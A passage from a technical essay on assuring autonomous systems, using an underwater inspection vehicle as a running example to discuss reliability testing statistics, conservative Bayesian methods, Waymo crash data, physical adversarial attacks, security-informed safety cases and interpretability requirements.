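- Demands are independent. If they come in runs of ten nearly identical pictures that all pass or all fail together, 29,956 pictures are worth only about 2,996, and the test supports a limit of 0.001 instead of 0.0001.
- The test follows the operational profile. Thirty thousand pictures from clear water provide almost no evidence about silt.
- The system stays the same, so the developer does not retrain the network during the test.
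- The tester notices every failure. This is hard when the system's own action changes what happens next. If a monitor brakes and the car does not crash, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that could also be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad describe the independence assumption as approximate at best, because one decision often affects the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) partly addresses this by modelling a separate probability that the system fails again straight after a failure. The assessor must then state some prior confidence about whether failures cluster.

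### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Some critical systems need failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that such requirements prompted their earlier work on the subject. Demonstrating this level with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand machines running in parallel.

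Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can by itself give enough confidence that software meets an ultrahigh dependability requirement, even if the software does meet it.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software. They also considered models of the software's internal structure and found that these too require an impractical amount of testing. For example, a system might use two separately written programs, each failing on one demand in 100,000, and fail only when both fail on the same demand. If their failures are independent, the system fails on one demand in 10 billion. But confirming this by testing the pair would take about 30 billion demands, and assuming independence could be badly wrong if both programmers misunderstood the same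 requirement.

None of this rules out measuring more modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, though it also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argues that developers should quantify software reliability where they can, because doing so helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He expects that standards will not require this, because it will not always be practical, and warns that developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. His advice to quantify reliability seems right for the underwater vehicle, where 99 missions are feasible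 and the result would affect decisions about the sonar and the silt meter.

### Using evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved part of the software correct, run simulations or built similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of the failure probability, and updates it after the test. A confidence of 95 per cent then means, as most people expect, that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure probability is below the limit, given the prior and the results.

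Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90 per cent confident that this fails on at most one demand in a million", but not a curve that also specifies the chance of every other failure rate. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the part of the curve that the assessor chose without justification.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to make it up. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, and a mathematical theorem identifies the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, a target stricter than the required limit p. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after n demands without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the limit p is:

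C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the target ε, and a bad one is only just worse than the limit p, which makes it the hardest bad system to expose by testing.

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that a system meets a target of one failure in a million demands needs about 7,500 failure-free demands to be 95 per cent confident that it meets a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident before testing needs about 52,000. The classical formula gives 29,956, but confidence has a different meaning in that formula.

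A widely cited RAND Corporation study took the 2013 figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers and calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Using the conservative method, Zhao and colleagues find that the car would need 69 million miles given 90 per cent prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given 10 per cent.

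Ninety per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before the car has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without learned components, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor could then look at how often similar subsystems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. A new neural network has no such history, so an honest assessor would probably have low prior confidence in the underwater vehicle's recogniser, and the developer might have to test it for longer than the classical formula gives.

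The method is conservative only relative to the beliefs that go into it. If the assessor had no good reason for the 90 per cent, the result of 7,500 demands is not conservative. Failure-free testing also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect anything better.

### One failure and the detail in the log

If one failure occurs in the example with 90 per cent prior confidence, the assessor needs about 123,000 demands in total instead of 7,500. That total applies if the assessor also believes that the failure probability can't be below one in a billion, since hardware sometimes breaks. If the lowest possible value is one in a trillion, the total rises to 192,000.

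This is because the worst case has changed. A good system might now be so reliable that it would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is bad. The assessor's guess about the best achievable reliability, which had no effect while the system was passing, now has a large effect on the answer.

Confidence in a monitor also depends on how much detail the log records. A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who see the type of failure with assessors who don't. Before any failure, both need the same number of tests. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can still regain confidence through more testing, but an assessor who knows the type, and has a lower limit only for the total failure probability, never can. This is because a good monitor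 might almost never fail in that particular way, so even one such failure is strong evidence against the monitor.

The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even when the assessor looks for the worst case. The problem becomes manageable again if the assessor can justify a separate lower limit for each type of failure. For the underwater vehicle, the log should at least distinguish missed pipelines from false detections, since only a missed pipeline is likely to cause a collision.

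The worst-case prior distribution also depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will run without failure in future. The prior that gives this result is not necessarily the worst one for a claim about the failure probability, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for another question leads to unjustified optimism.

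### Dividing the inputs into cells

These methods treat a classifier as a closed box that passes or fails. Dong and colleagues try to get more out of each test picture by also examining the pictures close to it. Their model has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's weight, the probability that the next input in use will fall inside it.
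3. Take random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's weight by its error rate and add up the results.

The failure probability per input, λ, is therefore:

λ = Σ (weight of cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

An invented case with three cells shows how this works. Real cells would be much smaller and far more numerous.

| Cell | Weight | Error rate | Product |
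|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Light silt | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Heavy silt | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0068 |

Heavy silt accounts for 1 per cent of use and nearly three-quarters of the errors. If it actually makes up 2 per cent of use, and clear water correspondingly less, the total rises to about 0.0118. The result is therefore most sensitive to the weight given to heavy silt, which the developer has rarely seen.

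The error rate in step 3 has to be measured against the correct label, because a robust classifier can still be wrong. Making a classifier more robust can also make it less accurate, as Dong and colleagues found with a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training the network on deliberately disturbed pictures made its answers more stable but cut its average precision on test pictures from 0.99 to 0.80. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

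### Checking the published example

The main worked example in the study uses points on a square, which belong to one of two classes. Two points of different classes are never closer than about 0.004 in the data, so Dong and colleagues divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They report these results:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary test data | 0.0180 |
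| Average error rate over all cells, unweighted | 0.002982 |
| Weighted estimate of the failure probability | 0.004891 |
| "Variance" of the weighted estimate | 0.000004 |
| Upper bound with 97.5 per cent confidence | 0.004899 |

The weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted average because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, and many of the points in use fall there.

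The published upper bound, 0.004899, doesn't follow from the other numbers as labelled. The study's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. If the variance is 0.000004, its square root is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation: 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. The figures for two other artificial datasets fit the same reading, allowing for rounding, so the column is probably mislabelled and the bounds are probably what Dong and colleagues intended.

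A more worrying discrepancy is that the ordinary test error is nearly four times the weighted estimate and far above the upper bound. If the test data follow the operational profile, both numbers should estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower cell average to the classifier's robustness, but robustness cannot explain why the classifier did so much worse on real test points. A reviewer should want to know the reason before accepting the lower figure.

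In the other artificial datasets, the weighted estimate is far below the test error where the data are sparse (0.0083 against 0.0800) but much closer to it where they are dense (0.0052 against 0.0079). One would expect this pattern if the model is too optimistic about cells that contain no data.

### Empty cells and other assumptions

To measure the error rate in a cell, the developer needs to know the cell's correct label. If the cell contains a labelled data point, the developer uses that point's label. For an empty cell, Dong and colleagues have the classifier label random inputs from the cell and take the majority answer as correct. This assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

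Suppose the heavy-silt cell is empty, and the network mistakes 99 per cent of its pipelines for bare seabed. The model takes the majority answer, "seabed", as the correct label, so it counts the 1 per cent of correct answers as errors. The estimated total falls to 0.0019, while the true failure probability is 0.0117. With two labels, the estimated error rate of a cell labelled this way can never exceed 50 per cent, however badly the classifier does there.

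Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong when the classifier performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest asking people to label such cells. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so people can't label them all. Developers would have to choose which empty cells to inspect, and those where the network is confidently wrong would look no different from the rest.

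The weights have a similar weakness, since the model assumes that the data represent actual use. Developers often balance their training data, with as many pictures of oil barrels as of pipelines, so that the network learns both. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this with past data, expert judgement or monitoring during operation, which is easier because estimating the weights doesn't require labels. But developers can only correct for known differences. Dong and colleagues' underwater pictures also came from a simulator, so their weights describe simulated missions.

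The calculation also treats the errors in different cells' estimates as independent. Over 62,500 cells, independent errors largely cancel out, which helps explain the very small standard deviation. If one blind spot makes the estimates for hundreds of neighbouring cells too low, those errors add up instead. The published bound reflects only random variation, so the true failure probability could exceed it.

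Dong and colleagues can't examine every cell for the underwater vehicle's pictures, because each picture has nearly 200,000 colour values. Instead, they take a random sample of the pictures they have, test small variations of each, and weight the results by how common similar pictures are. This avoids the problem of labelling empty cells only because it leaves those cells out.

It may also count frequency twice. If the pictures already follow the operational profile, common situations appear more often in the sample and don't need extra weight. In the three-cell case, applying the weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to a sample that already has 90 per cent clear-water pictures would give a failure probability of about 0.00115 instead of 0.0068. A plain average over the sampled pictures would be the better estimate for such data.

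The model is still useful for finding where a classifier is weak and how much each weakness matters in use. It needs to be checked against fresh, independently labelled pictures from real missions before it can serve as evidence for a number in a safety case. If the recogniser's limit were 0.0068 errors per picture, an error-free test on about 440 independent pictures would support it with 95 per cent confidence and would need no assumptions about cells.

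### Waymo's crash record

There is now a large amount of evidence from the actual use of driverless cars. The American company Waymo publishes a regularly updated analysis of its taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
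|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human drivers' rate, the cars would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes. They were in about 180, including crashes that were other people's fault, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The human rate is partly an estimate. Waymo starts from police reports, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. The conclusion doesn't depend on that correction, since without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. The figures for serious injuries and airbags include no such correction, so they probably understate the reduction slightly.

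An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo’s cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin, their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

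The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. At RAND's fatality rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing an 82 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death. RAND's rate is a national average that includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

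Inferring a reduction in deaths from the reduction in injuries assumes that automated cars have no rare fault that is unusually deadly. A fault that killed someone once in 100 million miles would hardly affect the injury rate, but would alone cause deaths at nearly the human rate. The figure for serious injuries makes the inference more plausible. Speeding, drinking and distraction are also among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo says its cars don't have these problems. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

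Software updates raise another difficulty because a new release starts with no miles. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, since splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. The result describes the service's past performance across those releases. Waymo says the crash record is not meant to show that a release is safe enough, and it relies on its safety case for that before the release goes on the road.

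The more confident an assessor is that a new version is no worse than the old one, the more of the old version's record carries over. Zhao and colleagues consider a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough, given strong prior confidence, to support their claim that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the next version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met a very strict target, but assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

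The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. The analysis covers only surface streets, and none of the five cities gets much snow, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways or winter roads. A company needs other evidence before it expands to either, and then a separate count of miles and crashes for the new conditions.

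Outsiders can check such counts only if companies publish them. US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS found that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

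## Security claims and the problem of attackers

Waymo's crash record and the underwater vehicle's error rates describe machines in ordinary use. Security is the ability to keep required properties when someone tries to break them. An attacker chooses situations deliberately, so the operational profile no longer predicts what the machine will encounter.

### Choosing the worst cell

In the invented three-cell example, the recogniser gets 0.68 per cent of all pictures wrong, but it gets half of the pictures taken in heavy silt wrong. Heavy silt is rare, but a saboteur can put it in every picture by dragging a chain along the seabed ahead of the vehicle, which raises the failure probability from 0.0068 to 0.5. With a copy of the network, the saboteur could also find out which silty pictures it gets wrong and try to recreate one, and the probability would then approach 1.

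Sabotage is hard to treat as just another cell because nobody can measure its frequency in advance. If saboteurs stir up silt for 1 per cent of pictures, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0068 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0117. But the 1 per cent depends on who wants to damage the pipeline, and it would rise as soon as saboteurs learned that the trick worked. Storms also stir up silt, but their frequency doesn't depend on how well the recogniser handles it.

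Failure-free testing has the same limitation. Testing about 30,000 random pictures without an error supports the claim that the error rate is at most one in 10,000. If the true rate is at that limit, an attacker who runs a copy of the network on 100 random pictures a second will find an error in less than two minutes on average. The attacker may be able to use that error against every vehicle that runs the same software.

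### Measuring effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, thought that probability could still work if engineers measured the right thing. They matched each concept in reliability with one in security:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| Pattern of use | Normal use, plus the attackers and what they do |
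| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |

Time is a poor measure because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach, and an attacker may spend months practising on a different copy. Effort can include money, hours, skill or the size of a bribe. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the probability that it withstands an effort e:

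R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest model, every hour of attack has the same chance of success. If the average effort to a breach is 200 hours, the chance of withstanding a 40-hour attack is exp(−40/200), or about 82 per cent. This partly answers the objection about the unknown 1 per cent, because the owner can describe how well the system resists an attack without knowing how often attacks will happen. To get a probability of a breach per year, the owner still has to estimate how much effort attackers will put in.

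Littlewood and colleagues raised most of the difficulties themselves. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall. But they also learn from failure, which should make it rise. For example, someone guessing among 10,000 possible passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first guess and a 1 in 1,000 chance after 9,000 failures. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody knew whether they did. Littlewood and colleagues also questioned the simplest model's assumption that a thousand people who each try for an hour are exactly as dangerous as one person who works for a thousand hours.

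They accepted that attackers invent attacks nobody had listed, and that security would therefore never have a fixed operational profile. However, they doubted that this ruled out using probability, since nature also produces situations that surprise the owner just as much. That argument is fair for the first surprise but weaker afterwards, because an attacker who finds a weakness can deliberately exploit it again, unlike a storm.

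The group wanted to settle such questions with experiments in which "tame" attackers tried to break into a system. In *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues described a pilot to find out whether they could collect the data. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) reported two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

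Later work returned to time as a measure of security. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey, describes a method based on the ratings of safes, which give the time a burglar needs to break in. The method estimates the mean time to compromise for attackers at three skill levels, but it needs other estimates as inputs, such as the average number of vulnerabilities in each zone of a network. The survey also cites Verendel, who reviewed earlier attempts to quantify security and concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis".

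A simpler measure, mean time to breach, comes from tests by a red team, a group hired to attack the system. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) defines it as the team's total time divided by the number of breaches, so 6 breaches in 300 hours give a mean of 50 hours. The figure applies only to that team and that version of the system, and it can't be calculated if the team never gets in. Effort has remained in use more for ranking attacks, where engineers don't need to turn it into a probability.

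### What a security claim rests on

A security claim has to specify what the developer is protecting and from whom. For the underwater vehicle, one might read: "An attacker with a boat, an underwater loudspeaker, the public manuals and two weeks to prepare, but no access to the vehicle or its operators, cannot bring it within 2 metres of a pipeline." The claim covers everything this attacker could do, so a single successful attack refutes it, however unusual the circumstances. It doesn't cover someone who bribes an operator, and the developer has to justify that exclusion.

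Developers then rank the possible attacks. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, by Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, describes a method for cars, developed in the European research project EVITA, that uses "attack potential" instead of likelihood. Engineers combine attack potential with the severity of the consequences to rank risks qualitatively. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, was a draft when the paper was written and came out in 2021. Engineers who follow it rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. One of its methods adds up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment that the attack needs.

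These factors are close to what Littlewood and colleagues meant by effort. But a feasibility rating is not a probability, so it can't go into a fault tree. It also leaves out motive. Nobody may want to jam the vehicle's acoustic signals, even if doing so is easy, and a hostile navy might fund an attack whose feasibility engineers had rated "very low".

Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, are good at refuting security claims but much worse at supporting them. If the testers fail, the developer learns only that those testers could not break in during the time they had. Proofs can support a stronger claim because they cover every input of a given kind, without needing an operational profile. This is why information-flow properties, such as the hyperproperty that a secret list of sites never affects the vehicle's broadcasts, are useful in security.

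Engineers can also prove that one part of the software cannot interfere with another. The blog post *no safety without cyber security* (2020) recommends using seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code has been mathematically proved correct, to isolate critical components. In the underwater vehicle, a kernel like this could stop an attacker who had taken over the radio software from sending commands to the thrusters. It could not stop an attack through the camera, because camera data is supposed to affect the thrusters.

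### Worst-case robustness and a stop sign

Suppose one in a million small changes to a picture makes the network miss a pipeline. Its average robustness, the share of random changes that leave the label alone, is 99.9999 per cent, and a test with 10,000 random changes has a 99 per cent chance of finding no harmful change. The network still fails in the worst case, because a harmful change exists. An attacker with access to the network can calculate which pixels to alter from how the output responds to each one, instead of searching at random. Dong and colleagues' cell model samples inputs at random, so it measures average robustness. A proof of local robustness covers the worst case, but only for changes within its limit δ.

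In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the practical risk from such small changes to be very low for autonomous vehicles. This seems right for changes to the digital image, since anyone who can alter pixels inside the vehicle could probably replace the whole image, but an attacker can also alter the object in front of the camera.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used stickers to make a neural network misclassify a stop sign. They had trained the network to recognise American road signs, and it labelled 91 per cent of its test pictures correctly. Using their full knowledge of the network, they calculated a pattern of black and white stickers that would make it classify the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They designed the pattern to keep working as a car approached and its distance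 and angle to the sign changed. The network misclassified the sign in every photograph from the stationary test and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they checked from a moving car.

The researchers attacked their own network, and no car acted on its output. A real car might also have a map that shows the stop sign. But looking at more pictures would not help much. The No Entry warning system described earlier confirms a sign after detecting it in at least 6 of 12 pictures. If stickers hid the sign in 84.8 per cent of pictures, the system would miss it on more than 99 per cent of approaches, even if the misses were independent. A robustness proof would not help either, because a white sticker on a red sign changes some pixels by far more than a limit such as 0.025.

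A car would not be secure even if no sticker could fool its recogniser. Guidance from the University of York describes an attacker who sends false data to the planner that sets a vehicle's speed. The vehicle could then crash into obstacles that its lidar, a laser scanner, had correctly detected. The attacker could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

### Three places for security in a safety case

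Suppose the underwater vehicle finds its position in murky water by detecting sound pulses from beacons on the seabed. Its safety case claims that this acoustic guidance keeps it at least 2 metres from the pipeline when the camera can't see. The evidence is a series of successful trials in silty water. An attacker in a boat could lower a loudspeaker and play false pulses that make the vehicle misjudge its position by 5 metres.

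The developer could deal with security in a separate case. Cobos and colleagues favour this for cars, because an attack can invade someone's privacy, enable fraud or disable an important function without endangering anyone. A security case is structured much like a safety case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes claims about preserving a property, which are broken down until evidence such as test results, code reviews or monitoring reports can support them. Specialists writing a security case for the underwater vehicle would cover the theft of its survey data, and would probably notice that anyone can imitate a beacon. But they might rank this as a minor problem, since the pulses contain no secrets. The safety engineers would keep citing their successful trials, and neither document would show how an imitated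 beacon affects what those trials can prove.

Security could instead be a branch beside safety, under a top claim that the vehicle is safe and secure. Bloomfield and colleagues say in the 2021 templates that developers could argue for security in a similar way to safety, but this "would involve a different set of lower level claims". For the underwater vehicle, these might be that only authorised people can change the software, that the site list does not leak, and that the vehicle accepts pulses only from genuine beacons. A reviewer would find the loudspeaker attack under the claim about beacons, and if that claim failed, so would the top claim. But the claim about acoustic guidance would still rest on the trials alone. If the security team later decided to tolerate some risk of false pulses, the safety team might not realise that it had to revise its own branch.

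The remaining option is to challenge every safety claim by asking how an attacker could make it false. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, apply this to an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The hazards stay the same, but the likelihood that they lead to an accident may change. Applied to the acoustic guidance, the challenge leads straight to a missing side claim, that the pulses are genuine. It also raises doubts about other parts of the case:

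- A backup may not be independent. If the vehicle relies on both sonar and beacons, one loudspeaker might defeat both.
- The delivered vehicle may differ from the tested one, because someone in the supply chain altered it.
- The evidence may be false. An attacker could tamper with a testing tool so that it fails to report what it finds.
- Attackers will become more capable, so a vehicle that resists them today may need replacing sooner than its hull does.

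Taken strictly, this approach would miss the theft of a site list if the theft endangered nobody. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud therefore add claims about the confidentiality of information that is valuable in itself and of details that could help someone plan an attack. They also expect it to be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The calculation for the diver and the £3,000 sonar depended on a probability of death, and there is no comparable figure for an attack.

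The challenge should also expose security measures that make the vehicle less safe. Suppose the vehicle ignores recall signals after three wrong passwords. This keeps out people who guess, but an operator who mistypes the password three times can no longer call the vehicle away from a diver. In a separate security case, the lockout could easily count as a success.

British official guidance supports the challenge in principle. *Security-informed safety*, from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes a safety case as "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security. Practice is less settled. In their 2020 study of road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues called security-informed safety cases "still novel" and noted that many decisions rely on expert judgement. In 2025, SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* still found little guidance on how to structure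 a joint safety and security argument. Some of the work can start earlier, with the requirements. In *An STPA-based formal composition framework for trustworthy autonomous maritime systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues use Leveson's hazard analysis method and formal models to derive safety and security requirements together for a surface vessel that recovers small underwater vehicles in a shipping channel.

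For the underwater vehicle, challenging every safety claim seems best, because it puts the doubt about false pulses next to the trials it undermines. If the survey data are secret, the owner will probably also want a separate security case.

### How a threat estimate ages

An estimate of what attackers can do may become outdated while the vehicle is still in use. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that by mid-November 2026 the organisations that assign identifiers to software vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the count, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives a slightly lower count from another tracker, 97,664 against 48,150 for the whole of 2025, and reports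 that the share attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled.

Few of these flaws can be in software specific to underwater vehicles, but a vehicle built on common operating systems and network software inherits some of theirs. Attackers are also getting faster at exploiting flaws that a supplier has already fixed. Google researchers quoted by Greig (2026), in *Google*, found that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit critical bugs. Publishing a fix can therefore make an unpatched vehicle easier to attack. An engineer who rated an attack's feasibility as "low" because it needed an expert and several months may have to raise the rating even if the vehicle has not changed.

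In the 2020 study, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after any update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears. Vulnerability disclosures had reached around 10,000 a month by the summer of 2026, so a developer needs an accurate list of the software on the vehicle just to know which ones matter.

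Fixing the flaws creates a problem for the reliability evidence, which applies only to the version tested. A developer who installs a security update every month can't complete another 2,995 missions with no loss of safe distance after each one, but skipping updates to keep the test results valid leaves known flaws open to attackers. Proven isolation between components makes this choice easier. If the radio software can't affect the thrusters or the recogniser, the developer can update it every month and keep most of the evidence about distance. An update to the recogniser would still need new evidence.

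## Interpretability as a requirement and as evidence

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly understand why a system produced an output. A safety case can use it as a requirement or as evidence. As a requirement, it obliges the developer to show that someone can understand an output in time to act on it or investigate it. As evidence, an understanding of the network supports a different claim, such as that the underwater vehicle's recogniser responds to the pipeline and not to the sand around it. An engineer who knew how the recogniser identifies pipelines could also often judge whether a software update or a move to a new stretch of coast would disrupt it.

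### Simple models, explanations and records

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, distinguish models that people can follow directly from models that need explaining afterwards. They place a model in the first group if a person could work out its outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. The rule "Surface if the battery is below 15 per cent" meets this test, but a network with millions of parameters does not.

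Explaining a network after the fact requires an additional method. A global method approximates the whole network with something simpler, such as a short list of rules. A local method identifies the parts of one input that mattered most to one output, often as a heat map over the image. Both usually give an approximate or incomplete account, so an explanation can misdescribe the network even when the network's output about the pipeline is correct.

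*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that defines transparency as the transfer of honest and relevant information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, in a form that is meaningful to that person. Manuals, design records and logs all count. The standard requires a meaningful form because a developer could publish every parameter in a network without helping anyone understand it. A survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found transparency in 73 of them, though the definitions differ.

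### Who has to understand what, and how fast

Here are two versions of an interpretability requirement for the underwater vehicle, with invented numbers:

- Vague: "The vehicle's decisions shall be explainable."
- Testable: "After a staged incident, a trained investigator who did not help to develop the vehicle shall identify what caused it to change course, within 30 minutes, using only the log and the supplied software, in at least 18 of 20 incidents."

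In the second version, the testers cause the incidents themselves, for example by covering the camera or playing false beacon pulses, so they know the right answers. An investigator who can correctly explain only 70 per cent of such incidents would pass about 3.5 per cent of the time. A confident wrong answer counts as a failure, though it would probably count as a success in a questionnaire about how helpful the investigator found the software.

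A requirement that someone understand an output in time to act is much harder to meet. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle needed the full 3 metres of warning to react, stop and keep its clearance, which left no time for anyone to read an explanation. The developer can make the vehicle stop before it asks for help, or accept that people have no part in that decision.

Bloomfield and colleagues expected explainability requirements to be easy to express and harder to meet. Their examples, logging and sending live data to a remote observer, are easy to write down because an engineer can check whether the log exists. A requirement about what a person understands takes more work to write, because someone has to justify the 30 minutes, the 18 out of 20 and the choice of incidents. One defeater in their templates is that a person who reviews a machine's decision may be swayed by it, and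 they suggest training, additional checks and clear displays to counter this.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The draft became the standard IEEE 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it has five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder. The draft had five categories: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the draft levels for robots:

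| Level | For end users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
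| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers supply tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels are practical to use because an assessor only has to determine whether each feature is present. The definition of transparency rules out false information, but these shortened levels don't specify how often the answer to "why did you just do that?" must be right. Compliance is also easy to achieve, since a system only has to reach level 1 for one group. A robot with a manual but no log could comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want a separate result for each group.

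They work through the example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, whose makers settle for giving accident investigators level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the underwater vehicle should have level 4. Its planner is an ordinary program, so it can log a true reason such as "turned to port because of a pipeline 2.1 metres to starboard". But the log would contain no reason why the recogniser reported that pipeline. If the recogniser missed the pipeline, the planner would have made no decision about it to explain. The investigator would then learn more from the level 1 recording, in which a person might see the pipeline.

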